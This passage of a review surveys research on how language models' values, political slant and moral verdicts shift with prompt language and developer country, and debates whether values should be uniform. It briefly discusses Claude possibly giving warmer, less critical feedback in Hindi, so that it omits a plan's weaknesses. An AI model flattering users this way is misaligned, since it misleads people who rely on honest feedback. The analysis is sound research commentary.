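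Wikipedia and news text also changed 7–35% of answers, so the shift may not show religious values spreading between languages. On average, only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. The examples that most influenced a given change also differed in content between training languages, and fewer than 5% were translations of one another. Much of the shift was probably a general disturbance of a weak model, whose answers had correlated poorly with people's even before the training.

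The best test on contested opinions is *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025). It used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Of 15 models, it kept the six whose answers were fairly stable under rewording. These models' overall left-right positions did not differ significantly between languages, although their answers were more favourable to environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

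Similar answers could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all five languages, or separate sets that happen to agree. To find out which, the researchers used DPO to train two models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos. They trained one version of each model to agree with left-wing statements and reject right-wing ones, and another to do the opposite. If the opinions were separate, only the English answers should have changed.

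The answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After training, Phi showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama showed one, on welfare, following right-wing training. In the formula above, $t$ was close to 1. The training used the same agree-or-disagree templates as the test, which may have inflated the effect. But when the models wrote short opinion pieces, the models given left-wing training still wrote the most left-leaning text, and those given right-wing training wrote the least.

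All five languages are European and have plenty of training text, and the toxicity experiments also found strong transfer in languages like these. Weeber and colleagues expect a model's opinions in languages with less text to differ even less from its opinions in English. But in the toxicity experiments, English training had the least effect in those languages. Both could be true if a model gets most of its Hindi opinions from English during pretraining, while later English tuning only weakly affects its Hindi answers.

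The study also doesn't show that training in English carries over better than training in other languages, because the researchers trained only in English. Training in Italian might have changed the English answers just as much.

Even when value training transfers well between languages, a model's answers can differ from one language to another. In *Clash of Languages*, the political slant of 11 models varied with the prompt language, although their developers had presumably tuned all of them to be helpful and balanced. If tuning shifts a model's answers by the same amount in every language, the differences that existed before tuning remain.

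### Moral stances

Experiments on moral choices are newer and don't yet include an equally direct test. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) created 12,000 dilemmas in which honesty, justice and respect for autonomy conflict, and translated them from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish. Without instructions, GPT-5 mini had similar priorities in all five languages, putting justice above autonomy in 68–74% of cases and honesty above autonomy in 70–73%. As with the political opinions, this agreement could come from one set of values shared across languages or from separate sets that happen to match.

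Instructions worked less evenly across languages. When told to put honesty above justice, the model did so 92.2% of the time in Chinese, 85.8% in English and 61.8% in Hindi. The Hindi figure was slightly lower than without the instruction (64.5%), so the model seems to have had trouble applying it in Hindi.

Further training produced much more uniform results. Two small Llama models then followed the intended priority in over 98% of new dilemmas in every language, including Hindi. However, Agarwal and Choudhury trained a separate version for each language, so the result shows that a model can learn a moral priority from Hindi examples, but not that it can carry one over from English. Because their dataset has the same dilemmas in all five languages, a researcher could test this by training a model on the English versions and measuring how much its Hindi choices change.

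Some indirect evidence suggests that such training would carry over. *Personality Vector* (2025) took the parameter changes from training a model on English dialogue and added them to a Korean and a Chinese model, whose personalities shifted in the intended direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls it an open question whether steering directions derived from English text work in other languages. Han and colleagues had already found that they can work for general values such as tradition and power, and Xu and colleagues found the same for directions derived from Chinese. But these methods change a model's parameters or hidden states directly, so the results don't show that preference tuning in one language would change verdicts equally in the others.

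### Claude's values in 20 languages

These experiments used small models and artificial tasks. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead examines 309,815 anonymised conversations in which users of a commercial chatbot gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. The sample has about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations come from two weeks in May 2026.

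The researchers took 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues had identified in Claude's replies (*Values in the Wild*, 2025) and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers used a statistical method to find values that tend to appear together and combine them into four axes.

| Axis | Values at each end | Languages nearest each end |
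|---|---|---|
| Deference – caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences – responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic – English |
| Warmth – rigour | Encouragement, positive framing – accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic – English and Russian |
| Depth – brevity | Nuance, critical thinking – brevity, compliance | English – Arabic |
| Candour – execution | Honesty, transparency – focus on results, optimisation | Dutch – Indonesian |

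Claude's responses differed most between languages in their balance of warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often praised people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

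Differences in users' requests could produce such a pattern on their own. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often and English speakers asked for critiques, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it treated identical requests identically. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, to test whether Claude was warmer in Hindi than these factors would explain.

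The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after these controls. This figure does not measure how much of the variation language explains. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture only about 1%, so these axes reflect real patterns, but most of the variation lies outside them.

For scale, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations closer to caution than the average conversation, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 closer to deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with those between conversations. A single user would hardly notice a difference of that size, but it could matter across millions of conversations.

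The measurements depend heavily on Claude's judgment. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. If it mislabels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, Claude will look warmer in Hindi even if it treats users the same way. The researchers tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some bias. Translations may also lack the polite phrases Claude uses when it writes directly in Hindi, which are the phrases most likely to be mislabelled.

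Users also differ in ways the controls miss, such as age, profession and tone. Many Indians could write to Claude in English, so those who choose Hindi may not be typical of Indian users. Controlling for users' values can also hide part of the effect of language. If a warm reply makes a user friendlier, the friendliness looks like the user's own, and the adjustment removes some of the warmth Claude introduced.

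The axes mostly describe how Claude responds, not which side it takes. A warm reply and a rigorous one can both advise someone to leave a job, so the results don't show whether Claude's moral verdicts differ between Hindi and Russian. The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether Claude's warmth in Hindi resembles that of Hindi speakers.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, or how many of them are desirable. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. This fits the toxicity experiments, where Hindi and Arabic were among the languages that English training affected least. But the differences could also come from the pretraining text in each language, or from Claude adapting to each language's conversational norms.

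The study can't separate these causes because it compares only finished models. Applying the same method to one model before and after preference tuning would show whether the gap in warmth already existed after pretraining.

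## Models built outside the English-speaking world, asked in home and foreign languages

Most of the models described so far come from American companies and were trained mainly on English text, so an American lean in their answers could come from the developer, the training text or both. Researchers can separate the effect of the developer's country from that of the prompt language by asking American and Chinese models the same questions in both English and Chinese. The table shows which people's answers each of the four combinations should most resemble.

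| If values come from... | American model, English prompt | American model, Chinese prompt | Chinese model, English prompt | Chinese model, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt language | Americans | Chinese | Americans | Chinese |
| English, in every model | Americans | Americans, less reliably | Americans | Americans, less reliably |
| the main training language, if that is Chinese for Chinese models | Americans | Americans, less reliably | Chinese, less reliably | Chinese |

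If the differences come only from misunderstanding and noise, answers should be more erratic in the language the model handles worse, but switching languages should not move them towards either population.

The pattern in the last row could also arise if a Chinese company tuned its model to fit Chinese norms, whatever text the model was pretrained on. A difference between American and Chinese models therefore can't by itself show whether pretraining or tuning is responsible.

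### Twenty models and two surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* tests all four combinations with ten models from each country. The Chinese models include DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5, and the American ones Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the MFQ-2 and 19 WVS questions about whether an action is justifiable, 20 times per condition. The researchers also varied the country label (Chinese, American or none). They compared the models' answers with those of about 500 people per country on the MFQ-2 and more than 2,300 per country on the WVS.

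The paper measures similarity instead of distance. It standardises the ratings of each person and each model to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the cosine similarity, which after this step is the ordinary correlation:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\text{model}}\, z_i^{\text{person}}.$$

Only relative ratings count. A model that rates every action two points lower than a person does still scores 1.

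Chinese and American models alike answered more like Americans. Similarity to Chinese respondents was lower by about 0.18 on the MFQ-2 and 0.30 on the WVS, even though the researchers compared Chinese people with answers to Chinese prompts and Americans with answers to English ones. On the MFQ-2, the gap did not differ significantly between Chinese and American models. On the WVS, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. (The WVS figures leave out five models that refused to rate some of the actions.)

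A second analysis covers all combinations of language, label and developer. The table shows how much similarity rose, averaged over the two populations, when each factor matched the respondents' country.

| What matches the respondents' country | MFQ-2 | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | +0.017 | +0.042 |
| Country label | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| Developer's country | +0.004 | +0.008 |

Switching from English to Chinese changes a model's similarity to both populations, so the gap between the two similarities narrows by twice the figure in the table, or about 0.03 on the MFQ-2 and 0.08 on the WVS. The prompt language had four to five times the effect of the developer's country, and its effect was in the direction predicted in the first row. But most of the gap remained, so the results fit the second row best.

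Ratings of care explain about a third of the gap on the MFQ-2. Americans and models rated statements about care highest, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. On the WVS, no single question explains more than about a tenth of the gap. The question about homosexuality contributes the most. Chinese respondents found homosexuality less justifiable than Americans did, but Chinese models rated it slightly more justifiable than American models did.

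The MFQ-2 somewhat exaggerates the lean toward American ratings. The Chinese respondents' average ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so even a model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would have seemed slightly American. But all 20 models leaned much more strongly than that.

### Hofstede's questionnaire

The psychologist Geert Hofstede designed a 24-item questionnaire about work and life, with questions such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect. The answers produce scores from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. For *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, five American and five Chinese models answered it as "an average person" from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The paper scores the results with

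$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{country's distance from the average country}}{\text{model's distance from the country}}.$$

A model that gave every country the average scores would get 1. The United States scored 1.99 and China 0.87, and only five of the 20 countries scored above 1. For the other 15, including China, the average scores would have been a better guess than the models' answers. The same error also produces a higher ratio for countries further from the average. A model that missed every country by 15 points would score 2 for a country 30 points from the average and 0.67 for one 10 points from it, so some of the American lead could come from the formula.

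Both the American and the Chinese models matched the United States better than China. The American models matched each country better when prompted in that country's language, while the Chinese models matched each better in the other country's language. The Chinese models also matched the United States better than the American models did, in both languages. Three of the five Chinese models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so these results may reflect Qwen more than Chinese models in general. Every prompt named a country, so the study tests how well models imitate Americans or Chinese people and can't show the models' default values.

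Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models. They included prompts without a country label and added up the distances on the six dimensions. Switching from English to Chinese reduced the average distance from China from 225 to 191 points and raised the distance from the United States from 109 to 145, so the answers were still closer to the United States. GPT-4.1, an American model, came closest to China, at 89 points when prompted in Chinese. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States in every condition, even with a Chinese prompt and a Chinese label.

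This questionnaire can produce strange results, which is a reason not to rely on any single score. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the default answers of Meta's Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran's, and they matched France's better than the answers of the French model Mistral Large did.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* reaches the opposite conclusion about developers. Two American and two Chinese models judged statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", which the researchers had scored on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. On all six, the models followed the pattern of their developers' country. But this comparison kept only statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the difference. It also used each group's home language, so its results don't separate the effects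 of developer and language. With all statements included, Qwen still matched Chinese values, while DeepSeek departed from them on three dimensions. Switching the language made no significant difference in most cases.

Other tests also give little support to a simple rule based on the developer's country. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning language strongly affected the verdicts of Ernie and DeepSeek but hardly affected those of Qwen and GLM, though all four models are Chinese. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested styles of thinking and emotion in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. Asked to pair a seagull with either the sky or a dog, East Asians tend to choose the sky and Americans the dog. GPT-4o favoured the East Asian kind of pairing more than Baidu's Ernie 4.5 did, and Ernie favoured it less in Chinese than in English.

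### Political figures and rival countries

The developer's country affects political judgments more clearly. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Israel and the Gulf. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the paper has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

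This method measures the tone of an ordinary description, which is closer to what users see than the opinions a values survey asks for. But it has no human baseline, so it can show that Chinese and American models differ, but not whether either resembles the people of its country. The scores for developers and languages are also relative, so a "favourable" group is only more favourable than the others.

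Both the developer's region and the prompt language made a difference, and often a similar one. Models from Russia, and models prompted in Russian, were more favourable to figures who support Russia or the Soviet Union. Models prompted in Chinese favoured supporters of China's government and were highly negative about its critics. (The paper's "China (PRC)" tag has a favourable and a critical version, and the negative ratings mentioned earlier belong to the critical one. They therefore agree with Waight and colleagues' results on Chinese state media.)

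The contrast was even stronger between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, whereas the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the developer and the language, it can't separate their effects. The regional averages separate the two effects better, but still imperfectly, since each model answered only in the languages it supports and the mix of languages may differ between regions. In *Clash of Languages*, models from five countries largely shared the same pattern across languages.

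Models from the same country can also differ. Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's. The researchers suggest this is because Baidu builds for the domestic market while Alibaba competes internationally.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training that creates such preferences. They compared the base versions of seven small models, four of them Chinese, with their chat versions. A base version has only been pretrained. The models read about incidents between two countries, such as a plane shot down after entering foreign airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Qwen 2.5's base version was nearly neutral about China in English, but its chat version favoured China with log-odds of 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1.

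In six of the seven families, later training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country, though this could be chance (p = .125). The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that moved slightly against China. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Although a base model might have a preference that this kind of question doesn't bring out, the Qwen result is hard to explain by pretraining text alone.

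Prompt language affected the results of some models. Mistral's chat version disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and slightly favoured it in French (+0.45). The English figure is unreliable because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards favouring China, but the shift was not significantly larger than in the base versions.

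*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* suggests that a Chinese developer's influence on a model's judgments may depend on the subject. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek rated misconduct involving institutions as less acceptable than four American models did (2.36 against 2.84 on a five-point scale). The difference was smaller in English (2.71 against 2.94). On private dilemmas in Chinese, DeepSeek was more permissive than the American models (2.12 against 1.79), though this difference almost disappeared in another experiment. The paper suggests that content moderation in DeepSeek's Chinese training is a more likely cause than a general set of Chinese values.

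Companies' incentives may explain both the survey results and the political ones. A Chinese company has strong reasons to control what its model writes about the government, and regulations require it to promote socialist values. It has less reason to change how the model rates divorce or compassion.

### Models from Russia, Korea and Thailand

There is little evidence from other countries. A conference poster by Baltsat, Kapitonov and Popov, *Language-dependent Moral Basis of Large Language Models in a Trolley Dilemma*, covers two Russian models, YaGPT and GigaChat, and Microsoft's Phi-3.1. YaGPT's choices in Russian correlated with human choices at 0.67, and Phi's choices in English at 0.18. The researchers take this as a sign that the language of the training text matters. But the two figures come from different models prompted in different languages, so either difference could explain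 the gap, and the poster doesn't give YaGPT's correlation in English. The result at most justifies testing each model in both languages.

Locally developed models don't always answer questions about local norms better than foreign models do. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested models that companies had built for particular countries or languages. On questions about customs, taboos and social norms, GPT-4o matched or outperformed the strongest of them, including the Korean HyperClovaX. In Thai, Typhoon, a Thai model based on Llama 3, did worse than a Korean and a Chinese model of similar size. However, these questions test knowledge of norms, and a model's own value judgments may not follow the norms it identifies correctly.

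How closely a model matches a national survey may not predict the advice it gives. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that among more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, questionnaire scores only weakly predicted which values people put first in concrete situations, such as family conflicts. A Chinese model that scores like Americans on the MFQ-2 could therefore still give advice that Chinese users find sensible.

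### Where an American lean could come from

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* offers three explanations for the lean in Chinese models, and its authors describe them as speculation.

One possible reason is English pretraining text, since about half of the text on the web is in English. The Hofstede study found that models matched a country better when more web content was in its language, but the United States is so far ahead on both measures that it alone could account for much of the correlation. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), DeepSeek removed text reflecting specifically American views from the training data for DeepSeek-V2, which then did worse on tests focused on the United States. Yet a small version of DeepSeek-V2 was among the 20 models that answered the MFQ-2 more like Americans. Filtering out openly American opinions may not be enough to prevent this, though nobody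 has compared the model with an unfiltered copy.

Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this, and DeepSeek's models have sometimes identified themselves as GPT-4. Such training could pass on American values, but it wouldn't explain where the American models got them. The explanation is also untested, and researchers would have to train copies of one base model on answers from different sources and then compare the copies' values.

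The last possible explanation is tuning. Companies everywhere train chatbots to be harmless, and the MFQ-2 defines care largely as avoiding harm, so this training could raise care scores in every country's models. Ryan and colleagues' before-and-after comparison supports a role for tuning, but only in Llama 2, an American model. Bladon and Bent made the same kind of comparison with four Chinese models and found that tuning moved three of them towards China, but they measured loyalty to a country, not moral values.

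Only tuning has been tested directly in Chinese models, and that test was on a different subject. Giving the MFQ-2 to the base and chat versions of the same Chinese models would be an easy next step, although a rise in care ratings after tuning could come from either harmlessness training or answers copied from American models.

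## Whether a model's values should be the same in every language

Knowing whose values a model's answers resemble doesn't settle whose values they should reflect. A developer that could set a model's values separately in each language would still have to decide whether they should differ. Three requests show how the possible policies differ. A founder asks for feedback on a business plan with unrealistic sales figures. A woman with a job offer in another city asks whether she can leave her widowed father, who wants her to stay. A teenager asks whether their father has the right to beat them.

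| | Same values in every language | Values adapted to the speakers | Fixed core, the rest free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Same criticisms, equally blunt | Softer criticism where speakers expect encouragement | Same criticisms, in the tone that speakers expect |
| Widowed father | His wishes and her career weigh the same everywhere | His wishes weigh more where most speakers think they should | Either choice is acceptable, and local custom shapes the discussion |
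| Beatings | Condemned everywhere | Possibly excused where most adults accept them | Condemned everywhere |

All three policies let a model use local facts. Giving a teenager in Kenya a Kenyan helpline number doesn't change the model's values.

### The case for consistency

One argument for keeping a model's values the same in every language is that people deserve equal treatment. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, requires models to apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations (OpenAI, 2025). For example, if a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem under the names Mike and Maria, the model must give both the same score. Likewise, a founder's language has no bearing on whether the sales figures in a business plan are realistic. If Claude's greater warmth in Hindi leads it to leave out a weakness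 that it would point out in Russian, the Hindi-speaking founder may borrow money for a plan that the Russian-speaking one would drop.

Safety testing gives another reason to want a model's values to be the same in every language. Suppose a developer puts 3,000 dangerous requests to a model in English and finds no failures. By a standard rule of thumb, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below $3/3000 = 0.1\%$. If the model's values change with the language, this result covers only English. The same assurance in 20 languages would take 60,000 requests, plus people who can judge the replies in each language. The worry is realistic, since Anthropic reports that its evaluations find differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests.

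Aiming for the same values in every language makes faults easier to find, because testers can treat any difference in values between languages as a fault without first deciding which answer is right. However, this aim doesn't make English tests valid in Hindi.

Bilingual users could also choose the verdict they like. In Li and colleagues' Reddit stories, Claude Sonnet 4 ruled against the storyteller 42.7% of the time in English and 44.8% in Chinese, and 15.6% of verdicts differed. The share of stories in which it ruled against them in both languages is therefore

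$$\frac{42.7 + 44.8 - 15.6}{2} \approx 36\%.$$

Someone who asked in both languages and kept the milder verdict would be judged at fault in 36% of cases instead of about 43%. They might get equally good results by retelling the story in English, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva found can change even more verdicts. The argument is stronger for a model like Ernie, which was much more lenient in Chinese, because a user who knows this can pick the language in advance.

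None of these arguments shows which values a model should have. A model that flattered every founder equally would be perfectly consistent.

### The case for adaptation

The woman's question about her father may have no single right answer. Societies, and families within them, differ in how much they expect of adult children. A model that gives everyone the answer most common in one society treats that society's view as neutral.

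According to Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, a universalist would say that such uniform advice gives every user the benefit of principles such as equality and personal autonomy. A pluralist would object that it rests on the assumption that one set of values suits everyone, and so fails people who need help with their actual circumstances. Pourdavood is sympathetic to the pluralist criticism, but doesn't argue that a model should endorse harmful practices or that universal principles have no place.

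Much of the appeal of adaptation comes from differences in circumstances. If the father has no pension and his town has no care homes, leaving may put him in danger, and even a model with strongly individualist values should point that out. The two policies differ only when the circumstances are alike. Suppose two women have the same savings and the same care available for their fathers, but one writes in Hindi and the other in German. A model that adapts its values to the language could tell the first woman that her duty is greater, while a model with consistent values could do so only if she had said something about her own beliefs.

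### Claude's answers and those of 90 countries

Pourdavood provides some evidence for the charge that uniform values are really one group's values. Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, 55 World Values Survey questions, five times each. Countries disagree strongly on these questions, so the results don't describe Claude's values in general. Claude's answers correlated best with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and worst with those of Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th.

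The paper also concludes that Claude's positions on most of the questions are beyond those of any human population. Its answers fell outside the range of national averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough data. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

This comparison exaggerates how unusual Claude is, because it measures a single answer against national averages. In a country where 80% of people answer 10 and the rest answer 5, the average is 9, so a model that agreed with the majority would still look more extreme than the country. One question, about having drug addicts as neighbours, allows only the answers 1 and 2. The national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have fallen outside the range of every country. On a summary scale of "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal autonomy, Claude scored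 highest at 1.88, just above Denmark at 1.87. The result for income equality is harder to dismiss, since Claude answered 2 on a ten-point scale and no country averaged below 4.37.

Pourdavood suggests that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, pushes answers to the ends of the scales. A principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response always favours the most tolerant option. But the study can't separate the effect of the constitution from that of pretraining or other tuning.

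In a second test, Pourdavood rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a father whose son has just come out as gay is torn between his wife, who wants to support the son, and his parents, who call it wrong. Some prompts began "I'm writing to you from" followed by one of 12 countries. Claude also rated where each piece of advice fell on the survey's scale, and a human rater largely agreed with its ratings on a sample of 40. Naming the country left the advice's position on the scale unchanged in 75% of 545 comparisons, moved it towards the country's average in 15%, and moved it away from that average in 10%.

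Some of the scales have only two or four points, so the ratings could miss small changes in the advice. The test also varied the country, not the prompt language. In the ten-dilemma audit described earlier, a similar sentence did make models' advice noticeably less individualist. Both findings could be right if naming a country changes how much models say about family without changing what they recommend. A woman in Bangladesh would then get the same advice as a woman in Sweden but read more about her father's feelings.

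### Majorities, dissenters and surveys

A developer who wanted to adapt a model's values to each language would need some record of what that language's speakers value. National surveys, which Dao-Sy and colleagues used, are the obvious source, but a match with a survey shows only that the model's answer is common.

One of Pourdavood's 55 questions asks how justifiable it is for parents to beat their children. National averages run from 1.2 to 6.0 out of 10, and Claude answered 1. A model matched to the country with the highest average would tell a teenager that the beatings are about as justifiable as not. The survey's respondents are adults, so that average leaves out the views of most of the people whom parents beat. Claude's answer is lower than every national average, but that is no reason to think it is wrong.

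Survey answers can also change quickly, as British attitudes to casual sex did. A model that followed the surveys would have changed its moral view within a few years without any new argument for doing so.

People who dissent from the majority have most to lose from adaptation, and they may be the ones most likely to ask. In the figures from King's College London, 17% of Egyptians find divorce justifiable. If they are five times as likely as other Egyptians to ask a chatbot about leaving a marriage, their share of those asking is

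$$\frac{0.17 \times 5}{0.17 \times 5 + 0.83} \approx 51\%.$$

A model that followed the national majority would then misjudge half the people who asked it this question. A devout Dane who opposes divorce faces the same problem if the advice is based on what most Danes think. Dissenters who know another language can switch to it, but those who speak only Arabic can't.

A model would serve people better by adapting to them than to the language they write in. The woman may write that she sees caring for her father as a sacred duty, or that she resents the expectation, and a model can reason from either view in any language. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Model Spec that OpenAI published in October 2026 has new guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people prefer.

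The new rules also include a warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Guessing a user's view of divorce from their use of Arabic would be a clear example. Adapting to values that a user has stated plainly also has limits, because it can harm someone else, as when a father writes that he believes in beating his son.

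### A fixed core

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the most explicit middle position. The company wants local versions of its systems to reflect "cultural norms and values", and is piloting one for students in Estonia. In ChatGPT, however, localization may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI's bans on helping with violence, persecution or mass surveillance apply everywhere.

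This works well for the business plan if tone and substance are separate, but praise can also carry information about quality. Hindi-speaking founders who expect polite encouragement may discount it, so that a warm reply and a blunt one leave readers with the same view of the plan. If they take the praise literally, the warm reply misleads them. Researchers could check by giving Hindi and Russian speakers Claude's feedback on the same plan and asking each group how likely the business is to succeed.

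The woman's question is harder to fit into this scheme. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI didn't want local custom to decide contested moral questions. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, a model was supposed to describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If a user asked whether to end a relationship, the model was supposed to help them think and leave the decision to them. By analogy, a model following these rules wouldn't give the woman a verdict in any language.

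A model that withholds its verdict in every language avoids imposing one, but its replies can still favour a side through what they mention first and how much space they give to each consideration. In Pourdavood's advice test, 61% of Claude's replies presented several views and leaned towards one of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's current rules also let a model take a side when a user asks it to. Someone then has to decide whether the side it takes may depend on the language.

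Few people would leave beatings out of the core in principle, but someone has to decide what else belongs in it. Under the 2025 rules, a model should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong, but it should also show respect towards less familiar institutions such as the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good reply would explain why communities value jirgas and mention the criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. If the teenager's relatives want a jirga to settle the matter, respecting the institution may conflict with protecting the teenager, and the example doesn't show which should take priority.

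Claude already behaves as if it had a core of this kind. In Pourdavood's test, 80% of its advice on gender and family gave a clear recommendation, and none deferred to the user's own culture or values. On questions such as abortion and euthanasia, only 13% gave a clear recommendation and 8.5% deferred. It is unclear whether Anthropic intended this difference.

Whoever chooses the boundary also has a lot of influence. OpenAI has explained that if its models judged for themselves which instructions were good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Writing even a short list of fixed commitments involves some of that. Pourdavood therefore wants people from many more countries to help write constitutions, and notes that an earlier experiment with public input drew on about 1,000 people, all American.

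### What developers have committed to

Anthropic has no published policy on this question. It says that Claude's constitution describes core values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary across languages. It also says that it doesn't know what kinds of variation users want, and that Claude's values "vary in ways we didn't deliberately choose".

OpenAI's current Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which gives local custom some role. Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and found the red-line principles unchanged. In the 2025 version, these included a rule that localization can override only the weakest level of default, except to comply with the law.

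That rule covers OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the rule too, but doesn't require them to. The 2025 version included an example in which a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action and the model complies. A company could therefore use an OpenAI model to build a chatbot with the values of its own country, within the limits on serious harm. In China, the regulations mentioned earlier already push companies towards local values.

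The written rules are also a poor guide to what a model does in Hindi. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, and Anthropic likewise relies on values that Claude can apply in context. If that judgment differs between languages, two users can get different advice without the model breaking any written rule.

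### Disagreements about facts and about principle

Better evidence would settle part of the dispute. Anthropic proposes interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, then relating the answers to the values Claude expressed. Researchers could study the question more directly by showing Hindi speakers several replies to the same request, without revealing which language each is typical of, and asking which they would rather receive. They would have to recruit speakers of different ages, religions and regions, or the results would again describe only the majority.

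Neither *Clash of Languages* nor most of the survey experiments found much evidence that the current variation between languages reflects anyone's values. Supporters of adaptation therefore have little reason to defend today's differences. They could agree with supporters of consistency that many of these differences are faults and still disagree about what should replace them.

Other disagreements would remain whatever researchers found. Suppose 80% of a language's speakers wanted models to tell beaten teenagers to obey their fathers. People who think children have rights regardless of majority opinion would still want the model to condemn the beatings, while people who think a foreign company should not overrule a society would still object to the model doing so, even if they also opposed the beatings.

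Equal treatment can likewise mean giving two people the same answer or giving each an answer that suits their life equally well. The difference is small for the founders, because both want to know whether the business will succeed. The two women with ageing fathers may want different things from the model. A study of users could show what they want, but not whether a developer should provide it.
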